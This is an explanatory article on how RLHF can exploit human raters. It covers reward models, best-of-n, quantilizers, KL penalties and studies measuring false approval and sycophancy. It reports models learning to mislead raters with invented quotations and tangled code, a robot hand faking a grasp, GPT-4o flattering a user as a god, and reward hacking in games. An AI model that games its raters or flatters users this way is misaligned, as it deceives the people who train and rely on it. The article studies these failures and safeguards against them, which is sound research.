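# Making human raters harder to exploit in AI training

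## How ratings train a model and how training can exploit the rater

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it when people can recognize a good output, such as a helpful reply, a fair summary or a neat backflip, but nobody can write down a formula for one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the modern form of the method. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game and picked the better clip, typically within three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach behaviors, including the backflip, that the researchers saw no clear way to specify by hand.

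Raters are the people who judge the model's outputs. The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The method's weakness is that training reinforces whatever raters approve of, and raters sometimes approve of bad outputs. An exploit is a feature of an output that raises the rater's approval without raising the output's quality.

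### From comparisons to a trained model

The best-documented early case with a general-purpose language model is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors who, before any rating, wrote good answers to prompts. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This produced the base policy, which is the model before it is optimized for approval.

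Next, the researchers sampled several outputs from the model for each prompt, and a rater ranked four to nine of them. Ranking collects data efficiently, since an ordering of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

The researchers then fitted a reward model to the comparisons. This is a second network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Fitting means adjusting the network until differences between its scores predict the raters' choices, according to the formula

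P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Equal scores predict an even split, and a two-point lead for A predicts that the rater will choose A about 88% of the time. Chess ratings convert point differences into chances of winning in much the same way. The reward model exists because training needs far more judgments than people have time to give.

In the last step, the policy produces an output, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each score, proportional to log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities of output y under the current policy and the base policy. An output that the base policy would almost never have produced therefore needs a very high score to offset its penalty.

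Training on human ratings improved models' outputs. Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer had to be based on a supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Developers kept the method because approval carries a good deal of information about quality.

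In practice, companies rarely run the pipeline just once; they keep updating the preference data, reward models and evaluation prompts, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that some methods, most notably Direct Preference Optimization, train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Developers also combine human ratings with other signals. In a 2025 outline of how it might align early human-level systems, Anthropic listed human preference data alongside preferences generated by models and rewards for measurable outcomes. A model judge, a language model that scores outputs in place of a person, removes the human bottleneck but has its own biases.

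### Measuring how hard the selection pushes

A developer can also optimize for approval without retraining the model. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n outputs from a model, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. In a post on the mathematics of the method, OpenAI reported that for WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the web, picking the best of 64 answers beat the version trained with reinforcement learning.

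With best-of-n, the number of draws indicates the optimization pressure, or how strongly the process favors high-scoring outputs. Reinforcement learning has no such number, so researchers usually use KL divergence to measure how far the policy has moved from the base policy. KL divergence is zero when the two policies give every output the same probability, and it grows as the new policy concentrates on outputs that were rare before. For example, if a developer keeps drawing until an output falls in a favored set, and one in eight of the base policy's outputs does, the KL divergence is three bits, one for each halving of the possibilities. That equals about 2.1 nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. For best-of-n, KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000 draws. In OpenAI's work on tasks such as summarization, true quality typically began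 to fall when reinforcement learning had moved the policy about 10 nats from the base policy.

KL divergence is a rough measure of how much a policy has been optimized. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, advise against using it to compare different methods of optimization. A policy can change a lot in ways unrelated to the score, and a tiny, well-aimed change can substantially alter its behavior.

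### Two gaps

An output that isn't good can get a high score in two ways. The reward model may mispredict the rater's judgment, which can be called the prediction gap, or the rater may approve of the output, which can be called the approval gap.

Failures in the prediction gap often look absurd. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, mentions policies that repeat rare tokens (fragments of text) because an accident of training makes the reward model score them highly. No person would approve of the result. As optimization continues, the measured score keeps rising while true quality peaks and then declines. Overoptimization is the stretch after that peak. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy earns higher scores even on new prompts,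 but those scores no longer reflect better quality.

Developers can reduce the prediction gap fairly well by collecting more comparisons, using larger reward models, and gathering fresh ratings of the policy's current outputs. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback throughout training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. But these remedies all make the reward model match the rater more closely, so they don't correct the rater's own mistakes.

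Suppose a user asks when a town's bridge opened. The right answer is 1931, and most of the base policy's outputs give it in a plain sentence. One output in fifty gives 1913 and supports it with a lively, invented quotation from a local newspaper about the crowds at the ceremony. A rater with three minutes and no access to the newspaper's archive reasonably prefers the answer with the quotation, because quotations are usually a sign of care.

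Even a perfect reward model, one that predicts this rater with no prediction gap, would give the false answer the top score. If the developers keep the highest-scoring of 4 outputs, they end up with the false answer about 8% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of the four contains the invented quotation. With 64 outputs, the chance rises to about 73%. Collecting new ratings from the same rater wouldn't help, because the rater would repeat the mistake.

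Nobody in this example intends to deceive. The base policy generates the false line as it would any other plausible text, and the ranking then selects it. Reinforcement learning has the same effect more gradually, by making outputs that scored well more likely, regardless of why they did. A model that understood its raters and tried to fool them might find exploits faster. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this, and warned that the trends they measured might no longer hold once models could.

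Experiments have shown the approval gap in practice. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated robot hand whose raters saw only flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the object and the raters' viewpoint, which looked like grasping to them. The paper also cites an experiment in which people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit.

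Much of the quantitative work on overoptimization leaves this gap out. Gao and colleagues call the omission the main limitation of their study, and OpenAI's post expressly sets the gap aside. When such a study finds that some limit on optimization prevents overoptimization, the finding is about errors in reward models, and the same limit may not protect human raters from being exploited.

### The rater's attack surface

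In computer security, a system's *attack surface* is the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out, according to the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute. A rater has an attack surface too, though the "attacker" is usually just the training process. The surface has four parts: how hard the process searches for approval, what reaches the rater, what question the rater has to answer, and who answers it.

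The risk of exploitation depends on the model as well as the rater. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR AI, 2023) argues that a system is less likely to exploit its evaluator when it is optimized for a goal largely independent of the evaluator's output, and that the likelihood also depends on how much computing power and information the system has. The paper is about AI evaluators, but the reasoning also applies to people. A gullible rater whose ratings are never used in training is much less likely to be exploited than a careful rater whose ratings are always used.

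Each part of the surface suggests a safeguard.

Developers can limit the search for highly rated outputs. In the bridge example, drawing 4 outputs instead of 64 cuts false answers from 73% to 8%, but it also misses good answers that only a longer search would find. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a cap on divergence from the base policy as the consensus recipe against overoptimization. Another option is a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of the base policy's outputs instead of taking the highest-rated one.

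They can limit the output bandwidth, which is the amount of information the model can show the rater. A rater who sees only "1913" and "1931" can't be fooled by an invented quotation or helped by a real one. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) discusses an extreme version, in which a human overseer may only process inputs from a limited set that others have checked in advance for anything that could corrupt the overseer.

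They can ask the rater a more specific question. "Which answer is better?" requires a holistic judgment, a single verdict on the whole answer, and a good quotation can influence how the rater judges everything else. "Does this line appear in the newspaper?" is harder to get wrong, provided that the rater can check the newspaper. A rubric is a list of such specific criteria, which are judged separately and then combined into a score.

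Or they can change who answers, by pooling several raters' ratings or by rotating raters so that no single person's blind spots shape the training. In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Christiano hoped to combine many cooperative agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them, partly by having the group break a large query into simpler pieces. How well these methods work depends largely on correlated error, the tendency of different raters to be wrong about the same outputs. For example, if none of five raters can get into the archive, all five may well vote for the wrong answer, 1913.

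### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorem covers every rater who meets its assumptions, including raters nobody has tested, but guarantees nothing about other raters. Gao and colleagues proved that if a reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then quality must on average keep rising as the score rises. In their experiments quality rose and then fell, so either the noise didn't fit the assumptions or something other than noise affected the score. Aouad and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much optimization can improve on the base policy, and showed that a suitable procedure can get close to it. The limit grows with the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. But their model assumes that raters err only at random, and mostly when two outputs are nearly equal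 in quality. It therefore doesn't cover the rater in the bridge example, who errs in the same direction every time, on a pair where one answer is false.

Simulated raters are models or formulas that stand in for people, so the experimenter knows the true quality of every output and can collect a very large number of judgments. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 draws. Aouad and colleagues used one with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. In both studies, the simulated rater's judgment defines quality, so there is no approval gap to find. A researcher can build in a gap, for example by making the simulated rater favor answers with quotations, and then see whether a safeguard helps. This tests the safeguard fairly, but only against errors the researcher thought of.

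Experiments with people include errors that nobody anticipated, but they are expensive and so tend to be small. Gao and colleagues said they avoided human labels because of the cost, since the effects are slight and estimating them takes a great many judgments. Measuring the false approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as right, also requires tasks with known answers, whereas developers rely on raters most for open-ended tasks. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers who evaluate a trained model by asking for human approval again will repeat in the evaluation whatever went wrong in training. Such an evaluation would count the invented newspaper line as an improvement.

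Annotation records, the logs of who rated what and how, are larger and cheaper to study, and they show how often raters disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. We can't infer from that figure how often they were right, or what would happen if a policy trained against them for longer.

Deployed systems have real raters, strong optimization and millions of users. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o so flattering that, in an example Lambert gives, it endorsed a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet. The incident is more convincing evidence than any simulation that the problem can survive a company's own checks. But it is hard to say which safeguard would have helped, because the public never sees a version of the model that differs in only one aspect of how OpenAI used the ratings.

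## How far training on ratings misleads people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the approval gap most directly, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They asked people to judge answers that a model gave before and after it was trained for approval, on two tasks with known solutions. People accepted many more of the wrong answers the model gave after training, although it had barely improved at either task. A later examination of the code found that the model had little chance of learning the right answers on one of the tasks. Training can evidently make errors more convincing, but the published figures probably overstate how much ordinary training does this.

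### The original experiment

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average some 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues cut each question down to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model picked an option and wrote an argument for it. Raters could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the programming task, APPS, the model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

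The raters were fairly skilled. For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 freelancers and kept 35 after a trial round, dropping inaccurate raters, especially those who blindly agreed with the model. For programming, they kept 10 of 20, mainly computing students. Raters earned more for correct judgments, and none of them knew whether an output came from before or after training.

The models were small, with 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model that predicted people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions and another that predicted votes on Chatbot Arena, where users compare replies from two models. For the programming task, they used a simulated rater because there weren't enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot, people had typically tried two or three simple test cases per program, so the simulated rater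 approved any program that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests. The correlation between its verdicts and people's was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one person's and another's.

| Task and training signal | False approval rate, before → after | Share of all judgments that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
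| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the increases in false approval as 24.1% and 18.3%, which are percentage points from the first and last rows of the table. In relative terms, raters accepted about 60% more of the wrong outputs on both tasks. With the task-specific reward model, they ended up wrong on 58.5% of their judgments, which is worse than random guessing.

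The false approval rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This keeps the comparison fair, but the sampling scheme leaves only about 100 such questions per task. If each output received one judgment, sampling error could make each measured increase roughly 13 points too high or too low. It is more certain that the rate rose than by how much, since between 71% and 90% of the raters, depending on the setup, made more errors after the model was trained. The raters weren't trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes both times on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs on the programming task.

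The outputs suggest what went wrong. The model invented evidence even before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, it produced plausible quotations full of statistics, like the newspaper line in the bridge example, and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. Its programs became more tangled, with fewer helper functions, so raters relied on running tests instead of reading the code. In one case, the program written before training had an obvious error and passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, while the one written afterwards passed 26.8% of them but every test the raters wrote.

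Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness instead of approval. Accuracy improved, and false approval rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the errors so convincing.

### The re-examination

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that, during training on the reading task, the policy received only the opening of each story because the code cut the text off after a few hundred tokens. When they had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, it classified 86 to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story and scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself.

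A policy in this position can't earn a higher score by reading more carefully, so it can only learn to argue better. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question, and then argued for it. The starting model that Wen's group released already chose B 88.5% of the time.

They then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can handle much longer texts. They had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's prompt. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it fell from about 52% to about 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing between two options.

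This result covers only one of the three setups, the reading task with the general reward model, and involved no new human raters. The experiment also changed several things at once. When Chandna and colleagues returned to the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the full text seems to account for most of the improvement in accuracy, while the new model or prompts seem to explain why the decline disappeared. Chandna and colleagues also used the new prompts to tell the reward model to distrust any quotation that didn't match the story word for word, a separate safeguard against invented evidence that many real raters don't have.

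More importantly, higher accuracy doesn't measure how convincing the remaining errors are. Suppose the errors left after the corrected training were as convincing as those in the original experiment. Before training, 51% of answers would be wrong and raters would accept 46.7% of those, so about 24% of all answers would be wrong but approved. After training, 28% would be wrong and raters would accept 70.2% of those, or about 20% of all answers. Raters would approve slightly fewer errors overall, even though errors had become harder to spot. In the original experiment, the same calculation gives an increase from about 22% to 35%.

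The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun that experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

The original authors replied that the flaws in the reward models were intentional. They argued that real raters with little time can't check a long article either, and that a reward model without the story imitates such raters. They also said that many companies have to truncate texts too, and that they themselves had never prompted the model to deceive or directly rewarded it for deception. The point about rushed raters is fair, but the raters in their own study did have the passage, and the paper presented its training as a standard pipeline without mentioning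 that the reward models lacked the passage. The reading result is good evidence about tasks where neither the policy nor the reward model can check the facts, but weak evidence about tasks where they can.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and that deployed systems that learned from users' feedback have already done so. But they object to treating this experiment as a measure of how often it happens when developers train on paid raters' judgments.

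### How biased the ratings are

Researchers also estimate the problem by looking for bias in the ratings. Most of this work concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. They had GPT-4 label each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and measured how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favored truthful responses.

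The same researchers set up a harder test with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they generated persuasive responses that agreed with the misconception and picked the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, scored these responses above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive falsehoods, but on the hardest misconceptions they lost 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. As far as the researchers knew, these raters didn't hold the misconceptions, so a wish to hear their own views confirmed can't fully explain why they sometimes preferred the falsehoods. Because the researchers explicitly asked the model for sycophantic responses, the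 test measures how raters respond to persuasive falsehoods, not how often ordinary training produces them.

More recent work finds only a slight bias toward validation in ordinary ratings. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a model to grade how strongly responses in three human preference datasets validated what the user had said. Raters preferred the more validating response more often than the less validating one, by 10.6 percentage points of all comparisons in the Anthropic dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on raters from five countries. In all three datasets, the model most often graded the two responses as equally validating.

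Much of this preference was also reasonable, since there is nothing wrong with agreeing with a user who is right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters still favored validation by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters leaned against it by 2.3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the difference comes partly from whom developers ask and how they ask. This bias varies too much between datasets to be a fixed property of human judgment, so there is some hope of reducing it.

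### How training magnifies a bias

A slight bias in the ratings can still have a large effect on the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. With the usual penalty for distance from the base policy, the ideal trained policy gives each output y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(β × score of y),

where π₀(y) is its probability under the base policy and β is the optimization pressure. A larger β means a weaker penalty. They prove that training makes agreement with a false belief more common exactly when, among the base policy's outputs, agreement is positively correlated with the factor e^(β × score).

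For example, suppose a user states a false belief and the base policy agrees with it 20% of the time. Raters prefer agreement to correction in 55% of comparisons, which gives agreement a lead of about 0.2 points in the reward model. For simplicity, suppose every agreeing answer has this same lead over every correction. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2β), where β is the optimization pressure. The policy agrees with the false belief 40% of the time at β = 5, 65% at β = 10 and 93% at β = 20. If raters instead preferred correction by the same narrow margin, agreement would fall to about 3% at β = 10.

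Strong optimization can increase sycophancy even when the reward model favors corrections on average, because a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can outweigh many ordinary ones. The average preference also has little effect when the base policy is confident in its own knowledge and almost never agrees with the false belief.

To see how often reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Whether training makes a model more sycophantic overall therefore depends on the mix of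 prompts as well as on the raters.

Sharma and colleagues had found similarly mixed results with Claude 2's reward model. The model repeated users' mistakes, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet, less often with best-of-n sampling but more often as reinforcement learning progressed. It was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so ratings can't be responsible for all of its sycophancy. In another test, they instructed a model to be sycophantic and selected the best of 4,096 responses to the hardest misconceptions. The reward model selected a sycophantic response about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge of truth. In about half of these cases, a truthful response was available but the reward model didn't select it.

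Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the policy agrees with a false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above the base policy's level. This needs a reliable detector of such agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector instead. They also conjecture, but haven't tested, that reward models become less sycophantic when one person writes the prompt and another rates the answers, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will tend to reward answers that agree with it.

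Other habits besides sycophancy can grow along with approval. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of its responses got the top rating, a 48% increase. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). These are counts of misleading language, so they don't measure how often raters believed something false.

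### Whether raters notice a swapped preference

Asking raters to explain or confirm their choices may not catch bad ratings. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters would notice if the system switched their choices. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For four of the pairs, the next page showed them the response they had rejected, labeled it as their choice and asked them to justify it. They raised no objection in 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star but, when shown the other response, which calls Lucifer a planet, praised its "specific and accurate information".

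The swap came after the choice, so the experiment doesn't show that the choices were bad. Some participants may also have noticed the swap and kept quiet, since 40% showed some sign of awareness. But the experiment does suggest that a sensible written justification is poor evidence of a considered choice. Wu also found that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. If many choices are this close to random, a superficial feature could easily decide them.

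Bad labels can also be hard to detect with the usual checks. When Wu flipped 10% of the labels at random, a reward model's accuracy on new comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points. When Wu flipped half of them, best-of-n sampling did no better than picking at random, even though the reward model's scores kept rising with n. Random flips only weaken the training signal, but a bias that raters share is worse because it pushes the policy in a particular direction.

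### The size of the effect in ordinary training

None of these studies measured false approval before and after training when both the policy and the reward model had access to the evidence, so there is no reliable figure for ordinary training. The 24-point increase is best treated as an estimate for tasks where neither can check the facts. The 18-point increase is better supported, but it comes from a small model and a simulated rater that ran only two tests.

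The increase is probably much smaller where a model can learn the right answer and raters can check it, and raters may well approve fewer errors in total there than before. When raters can't check the work, such as when they have a few minutes to read a long technical report, figures close to Wen and colleagues' are plausible, and developers increasingly want ratings for this kind of work.

A study could settle the matter by repeating the reading experiment with a current model and full texts. Its reward model would learn from people working under the same conditions as the final raters. The study would train some policies on approval and others on true correctness. New raters would then judge outputs from several points during training, without knowing which policy produced them. The study should report both the false approval rate and the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved,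 since the two can move in opposite directions.

Detecting a rise in false approval from 45% to 55% would take about 400 wrong answers from each of the two versions compared. A policy that is right 72% of the time would have to answer at least 1,400 questions to produce that many. Rating would take about 40 hours at three minutes per answer, compared with 150 hours for the original human study. Training would take more resources than rating, since each of Chandna and colleagues' runs with full stories used eight high-end graphics processors for about three days.

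## What theory guarantees when selection for approval is capped

Theorists have calculated how much optimizing less for approval protects a developer. The clearest result is for the quantilizer, which picks at random from a fixed fraction of the base policy's highest-rated outputs. If it picks from the top tenth, an exploit can become at most ten times as common as it was in the base policy, no matter how well it fools the rater. This helps only if exploits were already rare. The limit also covers only one round of selection, and companies usually run several.

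### The quantilizer's cap

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016 as an alternative to software agents that always take the highest-scoring action. If one of these agents were set to make money on the stock market, it might cause a crash because its score didn't account for crashes.

A quantilizer applied to ratings ranks every output the base policy might give by how much the rater approves of it. It keeps the top-ranked outputs that together account for a fraction q of the base policy's probability and discards the rest. It then draws one of the remaining outputs, with the same relative odds as under the base policy.

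The remaining outputs used to have a total probability of q and now have a total probability of 1, so each is 1/q times as likely as before. (If the cutoff falls partway through an output's probability, that output gets less than the full increase.) For every output y, then,

P(quantilizer gives y) ≤ π₀(y) / q,

where π₀(y) is the output's probability under the base policy.

Expected harm is the sum of each output's probability times its harm, which can be zero but not negative. Since no output's probability grows by more than a factor of 1/q, expected harm can't either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the limit as 10 times the base policy's expected harm for a quantilizer that uses the top 10% and 100 times for one that uses the top 1%.

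In the bridge example, where one output in fifty contains the invented quotation, a quantilizer that uses the top tenth gives the false answer 20% of the time. That is the maximum the limit allows, and well below the 73% for best-of-64.

The proof uses no facts about the rater, so it covers the approval gap as well as the prediction gap, unlike most theory of overoptimization. It holds whether the ranking comes from a reward model or directly from a person, even if the person is wrong about every exploit in the same direction.

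Taylor also proved that no selector with the same cap gets higher average approval than a quantilizer, because a quantilizer raises the probability of the most approved outputs as far as the cap allows before giving any to less approved ones. Exceeding the cap for even one output weakens the guarantee, since all the harm might come from that output. If a selector made it 50 times as likely, expected harm could grow 50-fold.

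A developer can get the same cap of 64 by drawing 640 outputs, scoring them all and picking one of the top ten at random. On average, an output appears 640 times as often among the draws as in a single draw, and each appearance has at most a one-in-ten chance of being picked, so no output becomes more than 64 times as likely. A quantilizer with this cap is roughly equivalent to a perfect optimizer that can send the rater only six bits, since 64 is 2 to the sixth power.

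### When imitating or maximizing is better

A limit on harm doesn't guarantee good outputs overall. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows when a quantilizer offers the best guarantee of quality. Carey treats an output's true quality as its score plus a correction for whatever the score missed, so the correction is negative for an overrated output. Carey assumes only that the base policy's outputs are, on average, at most k points worse than their scores.

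For example, suppose raters give the base policy's outputs 50 points on average, and the outputs are on average at most 1 point worse than they look. Imitating the base policy, by using its outputs without selection, guarantees an average quality of 49. A quantilizer that samples from the top tenth can multiply the hidden loss by up to ten, to 10 points. If the top tenth averages 70 points, the quantilizer guarantees 60, which is better than imitation. If it samples from the top hundredth and those outputs average 80 points, the hidden loss could reach 100 points and the guarantee drops to −20, which is too low to be useful.

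This calculation assumes that the rater never underrates outputs. If the rater can underrate them by up to c points, the guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q, because overlooked merits in some outputs may have been offsetting larger hidden losses in others, and the quantilizer may discard the outputs with the merits and keep those with the losses. If c is only 5 points, the guarantee for the top tenth falls from 60 to 15, far below the 49 from imitation.

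Carey's general results depend on which errors have a limit:

| Errors the score can make | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Overrates without limit, underrates by a limited amount | A quantilizer, with imitation as the special case q = 1 |
| Underrates without limit, overrates by a limited amount | Picking the top-scoring output or imitating, depending on the numbers |
| No limit in either direction | Imitating |

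If the score can't overrate an output by more than 15 points, an output that scores 95 must have a quality of at least 80.

Human raters make both kinds of error. Someone with three minutes to judge a technical answer may overrate a fluent mistake and underrate a plain correct answer. A fixed rating scale limits both errors, but the earlier example shows that a little underrating can ruin the guarantee about overall quality. So a quantilizer reliably limits how common exploits become, but it guarantees overall quality much less reliably.

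Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games, using a formula in place of a rater. In Mountain Car, the formula rewarded a car for being far to the right, though the real goal was to finish quickly. In Hopper, it rewarded a simulated robot for leaning forward, though the goal was to stay up and move ahead. In Video Pinball, the formula was the game's own score, while the true score deducted points when a player trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. Carey trained networks to imitate the highest-scoring fraction of recorded human play, using between 380 and 3,835 recordings per game.

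Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the formula in all three games. For example, the car stayed on the right-hand hill, and the robot leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better every time. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, when they imitated the top 1% of play, and they did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. The theory gave quantilizers a guarantee only in Video Pinball, and the networks only approximated true quantilizers, so the experiments are weak evidence about how much quality a developer can gain from quantilizers.

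### Best-of-n as a cap

Best-of-n sampling, which developers already use, also has a cap. It can make an output at most n times as likely as it is under the base policy, because an output must appear among the n draws to be selected, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance in a single draw. OpenAI describes the method as roughly taking the top 1/n of the distribution.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that best-of-n returns each output, assuming no two outputs have the same score. Let F(y) be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than output y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, the chance that all n draws score no higher than y minus the chance that they all score lower.

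Researchers usually calculate the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy as log n − (n − 1)/n nats. Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula is an upper bound and that the true value can be much smaller. If the base policy has only two outputs and gives each half the time, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when every output is rare enough that the n draws are unlikely to include the same one twice, as with most long texts. Mroueh's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the result to a family of other divergences. The divergence at one extreme of that family depends only on the output whose probability grows by the largest factor. Its upper bound is log n, which is equivalent to the n-fold cap.

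Suppose one in 1,000 of the base policy's outputs is an exploit, and the rater always prefers it to anything else. Best-of-n then returns the exploit whenever it appears at least once in the n samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The table gives the results for this exploit, a more common one, and a much rarer one.

| Outputs drawn | KL divergence, at most | Exploit in 1 of 50 outputs | Exploit in 1 of 1,000 | Exploit in 1 of 1,000,000 |
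|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 8% | 0.4% | 0.0004% |
| 64 | 3.2 nats | 73% | 6% | 0.006% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | nearly 100% | 63% | 0.1% |

While the exploit is still rare among the selected outputs, its frequency grows almost in proportion to n, the number of draws. The KL divergence grows much more slowly, so a modest increase in divergence can accompany a large increase in exploitation. Going from 64 draws to 1,000 less than doubles the divergence but makes the 1-in-1,000 exploit ten times as common among the selected outputs.

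Best-of-n selects slightly less strongly than a quantilizer with the same cap. On average, the best of 64 outputs ranks above 98.5% of the base policy's outputs, while the output of a quantilizer with a cap of 64 ranks above 99.2%. A quantilizer with a cap of 1,000 would return the 1-in-1,000 exploit every time, while best-of-1,000 would return it 63% of the time.

### Why a KL penalty gives weaker protection

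Reinforcement learning usually relies on a KL penalty, which limits the average change in the policy but doesn't cap how much more likely any one output can become. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of at most 3.2 nats from the base policy and returns the 1-in-1,000 exploit 6% of the time. Another policy with the same divergence could return it 56% of the time if its only change were to make that exploit more common.

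The problem becomes extreme when a few outputs get enormous scores they don't deserve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors with heavy tails, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential function. It proves that if such errors make the score heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high average scores while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy, without being any better than it. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

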